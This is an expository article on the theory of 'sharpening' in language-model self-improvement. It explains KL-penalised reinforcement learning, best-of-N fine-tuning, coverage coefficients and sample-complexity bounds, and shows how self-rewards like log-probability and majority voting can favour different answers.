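# Sharpening as a Theory of Self-Improvement in Language Models: Gains, Limits and Fixed Points

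## How can a model improve by learning from itself?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers usually improve such a model with more text, worked solutions written by people, or a checker that marks answers right or wrong. In recent years researchers have also trained models without this outside help. The model generates several responses to a question, a procedure scores each response using only the model itself, and further training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In a number of these experiments, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning problems has risen even though the models were not given the correct answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) presents the main theoretical account of these gains, which calls the process sharpening. The paper appeared in December 2024 and was published at ICLR, a machine-learning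 conference, in 2025.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so a model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Sampling generates a response by repeatedly picking the next token at random according to these probabilities and appending it, so two samples from one prompt usually differ. A response's answer is its final result, such as the number at the end of a solution. Many differently worded responses can share one answer.

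The product of several hundred probabilities is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the individual token probabilities. The log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a likelier response. Adding a token never raises the sum, so the measure tends to favour short responses.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness by taking the most likely token at every step, but it may not produce the most likely response. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates this with two-token responses. In a variant of its example, the response "uv" has probability 0.40, and "vu" and "vv" have probability 0.30 each. Greedy decoding starts with "v", because 60% of responses do, and so ends on a response of probability 0.30 instead of "uv". Finding the most likely response requires looking ahead, and the number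 of continuations grows exponentially with length.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with chosen responses, and training raises the probability of those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own responses, a function called the reward gives each one a number, and training shifts probability from low-reward responses to high-reward ones. For mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise.

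Unchecked, this can move a model far from where it began, so developers often add a penalty for drifting. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write the standard objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the base model from which training started. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over responses from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference. In the optimal solution, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. A large β keeps the model close to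 the reference. As β approaches zero, only the responses with the highest reward keep any probability.

### The information puzzle

Mutual information measures how much the value of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no processing of a variable can increase its mutual information with a third variable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the theorem to a model that trains on its own output. Let X be the capability that the training aims at and P the model's parameters at the start of a round. The model generates data Q from P and random noise, and training then turns P and Q into new parameters P′. If neither step draws on any signal about X other than P, then Q contains nothing about X that P lacked, and

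I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X),

where I stands for mutual information. The bound holds for every such algorithm and for any number of rounds. Information about X can leak away, and none can come in unless someone adds outside data or checks the output against the truth.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a closed loop cannot improve a model by matching the model's own distribution, and that improvement needs a criterion other than reproducing current output. The paper concedes that its theorem sets a ceiling but does not determine which method to use. The sharpening theory addresses that open question.

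Huang and colleagues accept the data-processing inequality but argue that the gain is computational, not statistical, because training makes what the model already contained easier to produce. Computing the probability of a given response takes one pass through the model, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model and prompt. Sampling N responses and keeping the one with the best score (best-of-N sampling) gets closer, but takes N times as much computation for every question. If developers fine-tune the model on the winning responses, a single sample afterwards is roughly as good as the best of N. Researchers call this amortisation, and it adds no new facts to the model.

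### Do models hold more than they produce?

The reply assumes that models contain "hidden knowledge", a phrase for which Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured hidden knowledge of facts. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled 1,000 answers per question, and had another language model grade them. A simple classifier that uses a model's internal states was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones than any score based on output probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

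That last figure is strong evidence that a model's output understates what it knows. It also shows a limit, since no procedure that learns from a model's samples can reinforce an answer that never appears among them. Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on questions with known answers, so its ranking already relies on outside help. The scores that need no labels, such as the probability of the answer or the model's probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, performed worse.

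Later work on stronger models points in the same direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that more than 70% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were failures to recall facts the model had demonstrably stored. Frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11–12% when they reasoned first. Extra computation recovered facts that a direct answer missed, as we would expect if the computational reply is right. The related work discussed in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) includes experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal states to get a correct answer it had not been giving.

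The companion premise, that models verify answers better than they generate them, is less well supported. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), controlled experiments with invented facts show a robust gap between verification and generation only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. Other researchers had found no gap for Qwen-2 on a standard set of factual questions, and on some tasks models seem to generate better than they verify. Sharpening therefore depends on the gap existing for the particular model and task.

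### Self-reward and sharpening

A self-reward scores a response using only the model itself, with no label or outside check. The self-reward that theorists study most is the log-probability of the whole response under the base model. It is crude, but it takes almost no computation and has a simple mathematical form.

Majority voting scores a response by its answer, not its wording. The self-reward of a response is the total probability of all responses that share its answer, which can be estimated by sampling a group of responses and counting how often each answer appears. In the training loop that Wang and colleagues describe, the most frequent answer becomes a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the missing correct answer. New responses that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.

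One can also use the model as a judge. A second prompt gives it the question and a candidate response and asks for a score, which becomes the reward. Huang and colleagues count this as self-reward too, since the judge is the same model. The method can be applied to essays as well as arithmetic, but it is limited by what the model knows. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that self-correction degrades when the critic has the same blind spots as the generator, and that internal feedback cannot locate knowledge the model lacks.

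Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that tilts the base model toward responses with greater self-reward. A fully sharpened model returns the response with the highest self-reward for each prompt. The definition doesn't require that response to be good. Huang and colleagues use a separate term, the sharpening mechanism, for the empirical claim that the responses with the highest self-reward also do best on the task.

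### Three responses, worked through

Suppose that a model gives only three responses to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to sharpen is to raise each probability to a power above 1 and rescale so that they again sum to 1. The result is the power distribution. With the fourth power:

| Response | Base probability | Fourth power | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
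| A | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |

If A is correct, the chance that a single sample is right rises from 0.50 to 0.87. If B is correct, it falls from 0.30 to 0.11. The operation is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which response is correct.

Whether sharpening improves accuracy on average depends on how good the original probabilities were. If a well-calibrated model assigns 50% to A, 30% to B and 20% to C on many questions, A is correct for half of them, B for 30% and C for 20%. Ordinary sampling is then right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases this to 47%, and always choosing A would increase it to 50%. The model therefore gains on average, although sharpening makes it less likely to be right on the half of the questions where A is wrong. This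 is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because taking fourth roots of the sharpened probabilities and rescaling recovers the original ones. Both sets carry the same information about the truth, and only the success rate of a single sample has changed.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that raising the model's probabilities to a power gives the optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the model's own log-probability. If β is the strength of the penalty, the solution multiplies each base probability p by exp(log p/β), which equals p^(1/β), so the result is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β). The fourth power therefore corresponds to β = 1/3, and a weaker penalty gives a higher exponent.

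With only three responses, training is unnecessary because one can read off the largest probability. For real responses, the rescaling step requires a sum over every possible text. Applying the power to each token separately, as low-temperature sampling does, gives a different distribution. In the two-token example, the fourth power applied to whole responses selects "uv" 61% of the time, while the token-by-token version starts with "u" only 16% of the time. Karan and Du approximate the distribution over whole responses with a sampler that takes a draft, picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. On mathematics, coding and science questions, base models sampled this way, with no further training, came close to versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning and sometimes beat them.

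The result does not carry over to every model and task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the same sampler, with exponent 4, on Qwen3-4B-Base using problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for greedy decoding and 9.58% for ordinary sampling. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling and below greedy decoding at 11.11%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that trailed off into repetition roughly doubled. Repetitive text can be highly probable, and on problems this hard for the model, the most likely response is often wrong.

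### Earlier forms of the idea

Self-improvement in language models draws on ideas that predate 2024. In self-training, which is older than today's language models, a classifier labels unlabelled examples and is then trained on its confident labels as though a person had supplied them. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, and from 2018 onwards several groups interpreted the resulting gains as evidence of hidden knowledge. Theoretical work on simple models followed, including a 2020 proof by Mobahi and co-authors that repeated self-distillation progressively limits how expressive the solution can be, an early sign that more rounds are not always better.

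Self-consistency voting dates from when researchers began prompting models to write out their reasoning. It samples several solutions to a problem and keeps the most frequent answer. The model itself does not change, so each new question requires as many samples as the last. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, published in 2023, moved from voting to training by fine-tuning a model on a curated selection of its own solutions. In early 2024, Yuan and co-authors had a model judge its own training data in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Huang and colleagues say they were the first to study self-training in a general framework that covers language models.

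### What a theory has to settle

Fourth powers can be calculated on paper without drawing samples, but a training run has to sample to find the likeliest response. If the model produces that response once in a thousand attempts, a few dozen samples per question will nearly always miss it. Once a sharpened model is formally defined, the number of samples needed can be stated precisely. How much sharpening helps depends separately on how often the response with the highest self-reward is also correct.

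Applying the same fourth power again raises A's probability from 0.87 to 0.9997, and further rounds change almost nothing, whether or not A is right. Because no exponent changes the order of the three responses, a model that sharpens each question separately in this way can only approach the accuracy of always giving its initial favourite. If the model uses majority voting instead of sequence probability, that ceiling is the accuracy of a majority vote taken before any training. Beating that vote would require another source of information, possibly the unlabelled questions themselves.

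## What has to be true for a model to be sharpened efficiently?

In the theory of Huang and colleagues, sharpening succeeds when the trained model reliably returns the response to which the base model gave the highest probability. The definition starts from a distribution μ that supplies the prompts, such as a pool of mathematics questions. For each prompt x, y*(x) stands for the likeliest response under the base model, or for the whole set if several responses tie. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

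P over x ∼ μ [ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε.

δ is the maximum probability that the trained model may give to other responses, and ε is the maximum share of prompts on which it may exceed that limit. A (0.05, 0.1)-sharpened model returns the most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. In the earlier example with three responses, taking the fourth power raised the probability of response A from 0.5 to 0.87, which is enough for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1. The target y*(x) stays the same during training because it always refers to the base model.

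### Scoring is easy, searching is hard

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives a short proof that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but no known algorithm finds a satisfying assignment quickly for every formula.

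The proof turns a formula with m variables into a small language model. The model's first m tokens are each 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, so every m-bit string, which encodes one assignment of the variables, has probability 2^−m. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model always stops there, and the response keeps that probability. Otherwise, the model splits the next token's probability between two filler symbols before stopping, which makes each finished response less likely. With three variables and an even split, each satisfying response has probability 1/8 and each of the others 1/16. If the formula has a solution, the most likely response therefore encodes one, so a fast method for finding the most likely response would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. Sampling from this model and scoring its responses still take little compute.

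*Parsing Inside-Out* proved in 1998 that finding the most likely string is NP-complete even for hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than large language models, although computing the probability of a given string is easy. Huang and colleagues give their own proof (Proposition E.1 in the ICLR version), which uses the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

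These results concern the worst case and don't imply that a typical mathematics question is hard in this sense. In the satisfiability construction, the most likely response to a formula with 100 variables and a single solution has probability 2^−100, so sampling would practically never produce it. Most of the positive results below assume that the most likely response turns up reasonably often, so one can find it by sampling repeatedly and keeping the most likely sample.

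### Why a probability above one half is enough

Greedy decoding can miss the likeliest response, but Proposition 3.1 shows that it will not if that response has probability greater than ½.

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which is above 1. If the product is greater than ½, every factor must be too. The response's first token is therefore more probable than all the alternatives combined, so greedy decoding picks it. The same argument applies to each later token, given the ones before it, so greedy decoding produces the whole response. When the most likely response has probability ½ or below, greedy decoding can miss it, as in the earlier two-token example, where that probability was 0.40.

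Training therefore only needs to raise the probability of the most likely response above one half on most prompts, because greedy decoding then returns that response on those prompts with no extra computation. This is why Huang and colleagues treat δ as a constant and pay more attention to how the sample complexity grows as ε shrinks.

### Counting samples

Researchers have few tools for proving how much computation a problem requires, but they can often prove how many observations it requires. Huang and colleagues therefore study sharpening in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework (Definition 3.2). An algorithm in this framework draws n prompts from μ, draws N responses to each from the base model, and receives the probability of every response, but has no access to the model's parameters. Its sample complexity is the total number of responses, m = n·N, which is a lower bound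 on its running time.

The framework leaves out some practical methods. Its algorithms cannot make the model continue from the middle of a draft, so it excludes Karan and Du's sampler, which regenerates text from a random position onwards.

The number of samples needed to find the most likely response depends on that response's probability. If the probability is 0.02, then 50 independent samples will all miss it about 36% of the time (0.98^50), and 150 samples will all miss it about 5% of the time. In general, ln(1/ρ)/p samples are enough to find a response of probability p with a failure chance of at most ρ (Proposition C.1).

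The coverage coefficient summarises this difficulty over all prompts:

C_cov = E over x ∼ μ [ 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x) ].

If a model gives its most likely response a probability of 0.02 on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. It is also about 50 if that probability is 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 1 in 4,800 on the other 1%. The coefficient averages the reciprocals of these probabilities, so a few very hard prompts can dominate it.

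The coefficient C_cov can be very large for long responses. If a response has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.97 each, its total probability is about 1 in 9,300. Short responses are easier to cover, and the log-probability reward favours them, so the most likely response may well be short. Huang and colleagues suggest that C_cov may be small for ordinary language tasks, because samples from standard models usually include a correct answer. But this evidence doesn't establish that C_cov is small, because a correct answer may appear in most samples even if each wording of it is rare.

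One remedy is to also accept responses that are nearly as likely as the top one. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues accept any response whose probability under the base model is at least (1 − γ) times the highest, and they prove more general versions of their theorems for this set. If 40 rewordings each have at least half the probability of the likeliest response, setting γ = ½ makes the base model more than 20 times as likely to produce an accepted response. The trained model may then return any of the 41 texts.

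Coverage depends on how the base model was trained, and a better fit to the training data doesn't guarantee better coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies a related measure, the coverage profile, which compares a model's probabilities with the distribution of its pre-training data. A good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. In the paper's experiments, the KL divergence from the data distribution fell steadily during pre-training, while coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who tracks only the usual training loss could miss a decline in coverage that matters for sharpening.

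### The lower bound

Theorem 3.1 sets a minimum cost for every algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate framework. For any ε between 0 and 1 and any C of at least 1, there is a collection Π of possible base models, all with coverage coefficients of at most about C, for which sharpening requires at least on the order of

m ≳ C · log|Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)) )

samples. The requirement applies to any algorithm that works for every model in Π, where "works" means that the trained model gives the likeliest response more than half of its probability on an average share of at least 1 − ε of prompts.

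The collection contains |Π| models, and log|Π| measures how much information an algorithm needs to identify which one it faces. In the proof, log|Π| is proportional to d·(1 + log(C/ε)), where d is the number of separate hard questions. The logarithms cancel, leaving C·d/ε².

An example shows where each factor comes from. Suppose 99% of the prompts drawn are the same trivial question, which the model always answers the same way. The remaining 1% are spread evenly over 20 hard questions. Each hard question has 2,000 possible responses, and the most likely one has probability 1 in 1,000, about twice that of any other. The coverage coefficient is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11.

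- Drawing a wrong response to a hard question rules out only that response, because the 1,999 others all have the same probability. An algorithm therefore needs on the order of 1,000 samples per hard question.
- The questions have nothing to do with one another, so it must repeat the search for all 20. This is the factor d.
- Only one prompt in 100 is hard, so it must draw about 2,000 prompts to meet 20 hard ones. With a fixed 1,000 samples for every prompt, the total is 2 million. The formula C·d/ε² with ε = 0.01 gives 2.2 million.

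One factor of 1/ε arises because hard prompts are rare. The other arises because the coverage coefficient is an average over prompts. Hard prompts make up a share proportional to ε, so the most likely response to each can have a probability as low as about ε/C without pushing the average above C. The proof sets this share to 16ε, so an algorithm cannot reach the target by ignoring the hard prompts.

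*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) builds the same kind of instance and calls the hidden list of favoured responses a "secret key", because knowing the favoured response to one question doesn't help with the next. Real questions share vocabulary and methods, and a network that learns to solve one equation usually gets better at similar ones. The theorem therefore shows that no algorithm can guarantee sharpening with less work given only a bound on coverage, but a particular language model may need less.

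### Best-of-N selection, then fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues analyse two families of training algorithm. SFT-Sharpening, named after supervised fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Draw n prompts from μ.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the base model.
3. Keep the response with the highest self-reward, which in the theorems is its log-probability.
4. Fine-tune the model on the n prompts with their winning responses.

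Theorem 4.1 bounds how far this falls short. Let N = N*·log(2/δ), and let ρ be the chance that the guarantee itself fails. The share of prompts on which the trained model gives the likeliest response no more than 1 − δ is then, up to constants, at most

(1/δ) · log(|Π|/ρ)/n + C_cov/N*.

The second term covers prompts on which N samples are too few. The inverse probability of the likeliest response averages C_cov over prompts, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds N* on at most a share C_cov/N* of them. On all the others, the likeliest response has probability at least 1/N*, and N samples miss it with probability at most δ/2. With C_cov = 50, N* = 1,000 and δ = 0.25, about 2,080 samples per prompt are enough for all but at most 5% of prompts. If the probability were 0.02 on every prompt, a few hundred samples would be enough. The extra samples are needed because C_cov is an average, so some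 prompts may be much harder than others.

The first term is the error from fine-tuning. The model is trained on the best-of-N response to each of only n prompts, and has to reproduce the best-of-N distribution on other prompts. This error is inversely proportional to n and grows with the size of the model class.

When both terms are small enough for a target ε, the total is

m = O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ·ε²) ).

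For constant δ this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm in the framework can do substantially better in the worst case. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the factor 1/δ is necessary.

The way the theorem's numbers scale is more useful for planning a real run than the numbers themselves. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that log|Π| is about 78 billion, and the formula, applied literally, would require trillions of prompts. The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning finds the best-fitting model in Π, but actual training may stop at a worse one.

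A further assumption, realizability, is that Π contains the best-of-N distribution, so that some setting of the network's parameters can reproduce it. This fails even for a very simple model (Proposition E.2). In that model a response has two tokens, and the network cannot distinguish two of the possible first tokens, a and b, so it must always give them equal probability. Nearly every response starts with one of them. After b, one particular second token is almost certain, whereas after a, the second token is equally likely to be anything in a large vocabulary. The most likely response therefore starts with b and has a probability close to ½, and all the others are rare. Training cannot raise that probability above ½, because a is always as likely as b. Sampling works well here, since ten draws from the base model would include the most likely response about 99.9% of the time.

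Large networks are far more flexible than this, but the theorem does not settle whether they are flexible enough. Huang and colleagues distinguish parallel computation, such as the N independent attempts in best-of-N, from serial computation, such as a long chain of reasoning. Fine-tuning can compress the parallel attempts, but Huang and colleagues cite other work showing that it cannot compress serial computation. A model that has to reason at length to give a good response will still have to do so after sharpening.

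### Letting the number of samples vary

In the example with 20 hard questions, most of the 2 million samples go to the trivial prompt, which needs only one. An adaptive version of SFT-Sharpening saves them by deciding when to stop on each prompt separately. With μ now standing for a stopping parameter set to ln(2/δ), the algorithm keeps sampling until the number of samples k satisfies

k ≥ μ / (highest probability seen so far).

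For δ = 0.1, μ is about 3. If the best response so far has probability 0.5, the algorithm stops after 6 samples, and if it has probability 0.02, after 150. It can't stop too early on a hard prompt, because no response has a probability above p*, the probability of the likeliest one, so the algorithm always draws at least μ/p* samples. By then it has found the likeliest response with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The expected number of samples is at most (μ + 1)/p*.

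Averaged over prompts, the number of samples per prompt is proportional to C_cov, where the fixed-N version needs C_cov/ε. The total falls to

O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ·ε) ).

In the example, about 1,980 easy prompts take roughly one sample each and 20 hard prompts take about 1,000 each, for a total of around 22,000. This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, which assumes the same N for every prompt. Theorem D.2 gives a lower bound on the number of samples adaptive algorithms need, and this bound also grows as 1/ε.

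The stopping rule works because, unusually for a reward, log-probability also determines how often a response appears. When a model scores responses as a judge instead, a high score doesn't indicate how many samples it would take to find a better response, so the rule doesn't carry over directly to that kind of self-reward.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-N selection discards every response except the winner. The other family, RLHF-Sharpening, is named after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but uses the model's own log-probability in place of human judgement. It uses the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, so its exact solution is the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β.

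To approximate the solution, Huang and colleagues adapt Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an existing method that trains on pairs of responses. The algorithm draws n prompts and two responses to each, y and y′. It then fits a model so that, for each pair,

β · [ log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_base(y′|x)) ]

is as close as possible to log π_base(y|x) − log π_base(y′|x), with closeness measured by squared error. Suppose that y has log-probability −20, y′ has −23, and β is 0.5. The reward difference is 3, so training should raise the logarithm of the odds between them by 3/0.5 = 6, from 3 to 9. That is the result of cubing the base probabilities, as an exponent of 1 + 1/β = 3 requires.

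Theorem 4.2 gives the cost:

m = Õ( C_conc · log³(C_loss·|Π|/ρ) / (γ² · δ² · ε²) ),

where Õ hides further logarithmic factors and γ here denotes the margin defined below. Two responses per prompt are enough, so the algorithm needs more prompts but far fewer samples for each. The dependence on ε is the same as for SFT-Sharpening with a fixed N. The dependence on δ is worse, and the theorem needs three assumptions.

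**Realizability** now means that Π contains the power distribution. As with best-of-N, the two-token model above violates it.

**Margin** means that on every prompt the most likely response is at least 1 + γ times as likely as any response outside the top set. This rules out close runners-up, which must be common in ordinary language, since swapping a comma or a synonym barely changes a response's probability. Small margins are hard for reinforcement learning because it optimises average reward. If the two best responses have probabilities 0.0200 and 0.0198, a model that always returns the runner-up loses only 0.01 in reward, so the algorithm must optimise very precisely to separate them. With γ near 0.01, the factor 1/γ² is about 10,000. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it keeps the higher-scoring response however small the gap.

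The margin also determines how much sharpening is necessary. Suppose the most likely response is twice as likely as each of a million others. Raising the probabilities to the 25th power makes it about 34 million times as likely as each, so all the others together hold less than 3% of the probability. With a margin of only 1%, the same result would require an exponent of about 1,740. The sampling experiments in the previous section used an exponent of 4, so the guarantee applies to much stronger sharpening than those experiments used.

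**Concentrability** limits how far any model in Π may depart from the base model. C_conc is an upper bound, for every model π in Π, on the average of π(y|x)/π_base(y|x) over responses drawn from π. If a model always returns a response that the base model gives with probability one in a million, its average is 1 million. A flexible network can presumably represent such a model, in which case C_conc is at least 1 million even when the base model's most likely response is easy to sample. C_conc is never smaller than C_cov and is usually larger. Huang and colleagues expect that an algorithm that avoids responses with little supporting data could remove this assumption.

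The other constant, C_loss, controls how widely the log-probabilities can range, and it must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. Only its logarithm enters the bound, so this requirement is considered mild.

On these guarantees alone, SFT-Sharpening looks better because it requires no margin and depends on a smaller coverage constant. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the algorithm can choose what to sample.

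### Exploring beyond the base model's samples

Both methods so far learn only from the base model's responses. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which Xie and co-authors introduced in 2024, also samples from the model being trained. In each round it draws a prompt, samples one response from the current model and one from the base model, and adds the pair to its data. It then refits the model to all the reward differences collected so far, with a bonus for lowering the probability of responses already drawn from the base model. This steers the next round towards responses the algorithm has little information about.

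Theorem 4.3 bounds the cost of a slightly modified version at

m = Õ( SEC(Π) · log(|Π|/ρ) / (γ² · δ² · ε²) ),

and the coverage coefficient no longer appears. In its place is the sequential extrapolation coefficient, SEC(Π). It measures how much a model that fits all past data can still err on new responses, added up over the rounds. If responses have nothing in common, every new one can be a surprise and the coefficient is large. If a few measurements determine the rest, it is small. Realizability and the margin remain as assumptions, and the log-probabilities must also be bounded.

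A linear softmax model describes each response y to a prompt x by a list of d features, φ(x, y), and gives it a probability proportional to exp(⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩). Here θ is a list of d parameters, and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The difference in log-probability between two responses to the same prompt is therefore linear in their features. After enough well-chosen comparisons, the algorithm can work out θ and so predict the score of a response it has never seen. For this class, SEC(Π) is proportional to d, up to logarithms.

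Example J.1 in the paper uses a single prompt whose responses are points on a sphere in d dimensions. The points are all at least a fixed distance apart, and their number grows exponentially with d. The base model gives one point, y*, the highest probability, and the closer another point is to y*, the more probable it is. No response is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as any other. With a million responses, y* would have a probability of at most about 7 in a million, and a sampler would need well over 100,000 draws to have a good chance of seeing it. The number of samples SFT-Sharpening needs therefore grows exponentially with d. The number XPO needs grows only as a power of d (Theorem J.3), because every scored point, however far from y*, gives information about the direction of y*.

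This doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose hard questions have no such structure. XPO also has slightly more freedom than the sample-and-evaluate framework allows, since it can query the probability of a response it has not drawn from the base model.

Huang and colleagues call the example stylised. Anyone who knew θ could sharpen the model without training by multiplying θ by a constant, so the problem is interesting only because the algorithm has no access to θ. A more serious gap is that the linear softmax model chooses a whole response at once, whereas a language model builds its response token by token. When a model makes two linear softmax choices in sequence, the sharpened version can fall outside the class, as the example with tokens a and b shows. Exploration can remove the need for coverage when responses share a simple structure. But applying Theorem 4.3 to a large neural network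 would require a bound on its sequential extrapolation coefficient, and Huang and colleagues prove one only for the linear case.

### The likeliest response can be wrong

The theorems define success as producing y*(x), the base model's most likely response to the prompt x, so they would hold even if all of these responses were false. No theorem in the paper supports the sharpening mechanism, the empirical claim that a model's most likely responses tend to be good.

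If we know how often the base model's most likely response is correct, the guarantees also bound the sharpened model's accuracy. Suppose this response is unique on every prompt and correct on 60% of them, and training produces a (0.05, 0.1)-sharpened model. Greedy decoding then returns the base model's most likely response on at least 95% of prompts, so its accuracy is between 55% and 65%. More samples and better optimisation can shrink ε, here 0.05, which narrows the range towards 60%. An accuracy of 60% is a gain only if the base model was less accurate than that.

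## Does training favour the likeliest response or the most common answer?

Huang and colleagues allow any self-reward in their definition of sharpening, but they prove their theorems only for the log-probability of the whole response. The choice matters because another self-reward can rank the same responses in the opposite order. Suppose a model has eleven possible responses to a question. One response, with probability 0.20, ends in answer A. Ten differently worded responses, with probability 0.08 each, end in answer B. The most likely response gives A, but the model answers B 80% of the time.

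In a group of 11 samples, the response that ends in A appears at least once about 91% of the time. Best-of-N selection by log-probability picks it whenever it appears, because no other response scores as high. A majority vote over the same 11 samples returns A only about 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the best-of-11 winners therefore teaches the model to answer A, while fine-tuning on the winners of the vote teaches it to answer B. Neither method uses any information about which answer is correct.

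### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty separates the two answers in the same way, and here one can calculate the result exactly. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the base model's probability of response y, r(y) for its reward and q(y) for its probability under the trained model. Training tries to maximise

Σ q(y)·r(y) − β · Σ q(y)·log( q(y)/π(y) ),

where both sums run over all responses. Tomihari and Sato restate the standard proof of what the best q looks like:

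1. Define f(y) = π(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of f(y) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log( f(y)/π(y) ).
2. Put this into the objective. The terms in log π(y) cancel, and what remains is −β·Σ q(y)·log( q(y)/f(y) ). This equals −β times the KL divergence between q and the distribution f/Z, plus β·log Z.
3. Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore at its largest when q = f/Z.

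When the reward is log π(y), f(y) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β), so the optimum is the power distribution with exponent 1 + 1/β.

In the earlier example, with response probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty makes a compromise optimal. With β = 1/3, the untrained model scores −1.03, its average log-probability, with no penalty. A model that always returns the most likely response has a higher average, −0.69, but a penalty of 0.23 lowers its score to −0.92. The fourth-power distribution has the highest possible score, −0.88.

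In the example with answers A and B, an exponent of 4 gives A a weight of 0.20⁴ = 0.0016 and B a weight of 10 × 0.08⁴ ≈ 0.0004. After rescaling, A's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.80. The two answers are equally likely at an exponent of about 2.5. Below that, B remains more common, although A's probability rises at any exponent above 1.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for any reward, so the same formula applies to a majority-vote reward. This reward gives 1 to each of the ten responses that end in B and 0 to the response that ends in A, so with β = 1/3 the weight of each B response is multiplied by e³, or about 20. Rewarding each response with the logarithm of its answer's total probability instead gives a power distribution over answers, in which A has weight 0.20⁴ and B has weight 0.80⁴.

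| Self-reward (β = 1/3) | Share of answer A | Share of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Log-probability of the response | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 if the answer matches the majority, 0 if not | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Log of the answer's total probability | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The ten B responses remain equally likely under both rewards that depend only on the answer. In the ideal solution, training with such a reward changes how often the model gives each answer, but not how it words that answer.

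Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives another ranking. For example, a 10-token response might have probability 1 in 100 and a 100-token response probability 1 in a million. The short response is 10,000 times as likely, but the long one ranks higher per token, with an average log-probability of −0.14 against −0.46. Tomihari and Sato assume responses of a fixed length in their proofs, so both measures give the same ranking there. In their experiments, they report the average per token for responses of varying length, so the self-reward they measure is not quite the reward in their theorem.

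### Why a lower temperature gives a different distribution

Sampling at temperature 1/α applies the power α to each token separately. This does not give the power distribution, as the two-token example in the first section showed.

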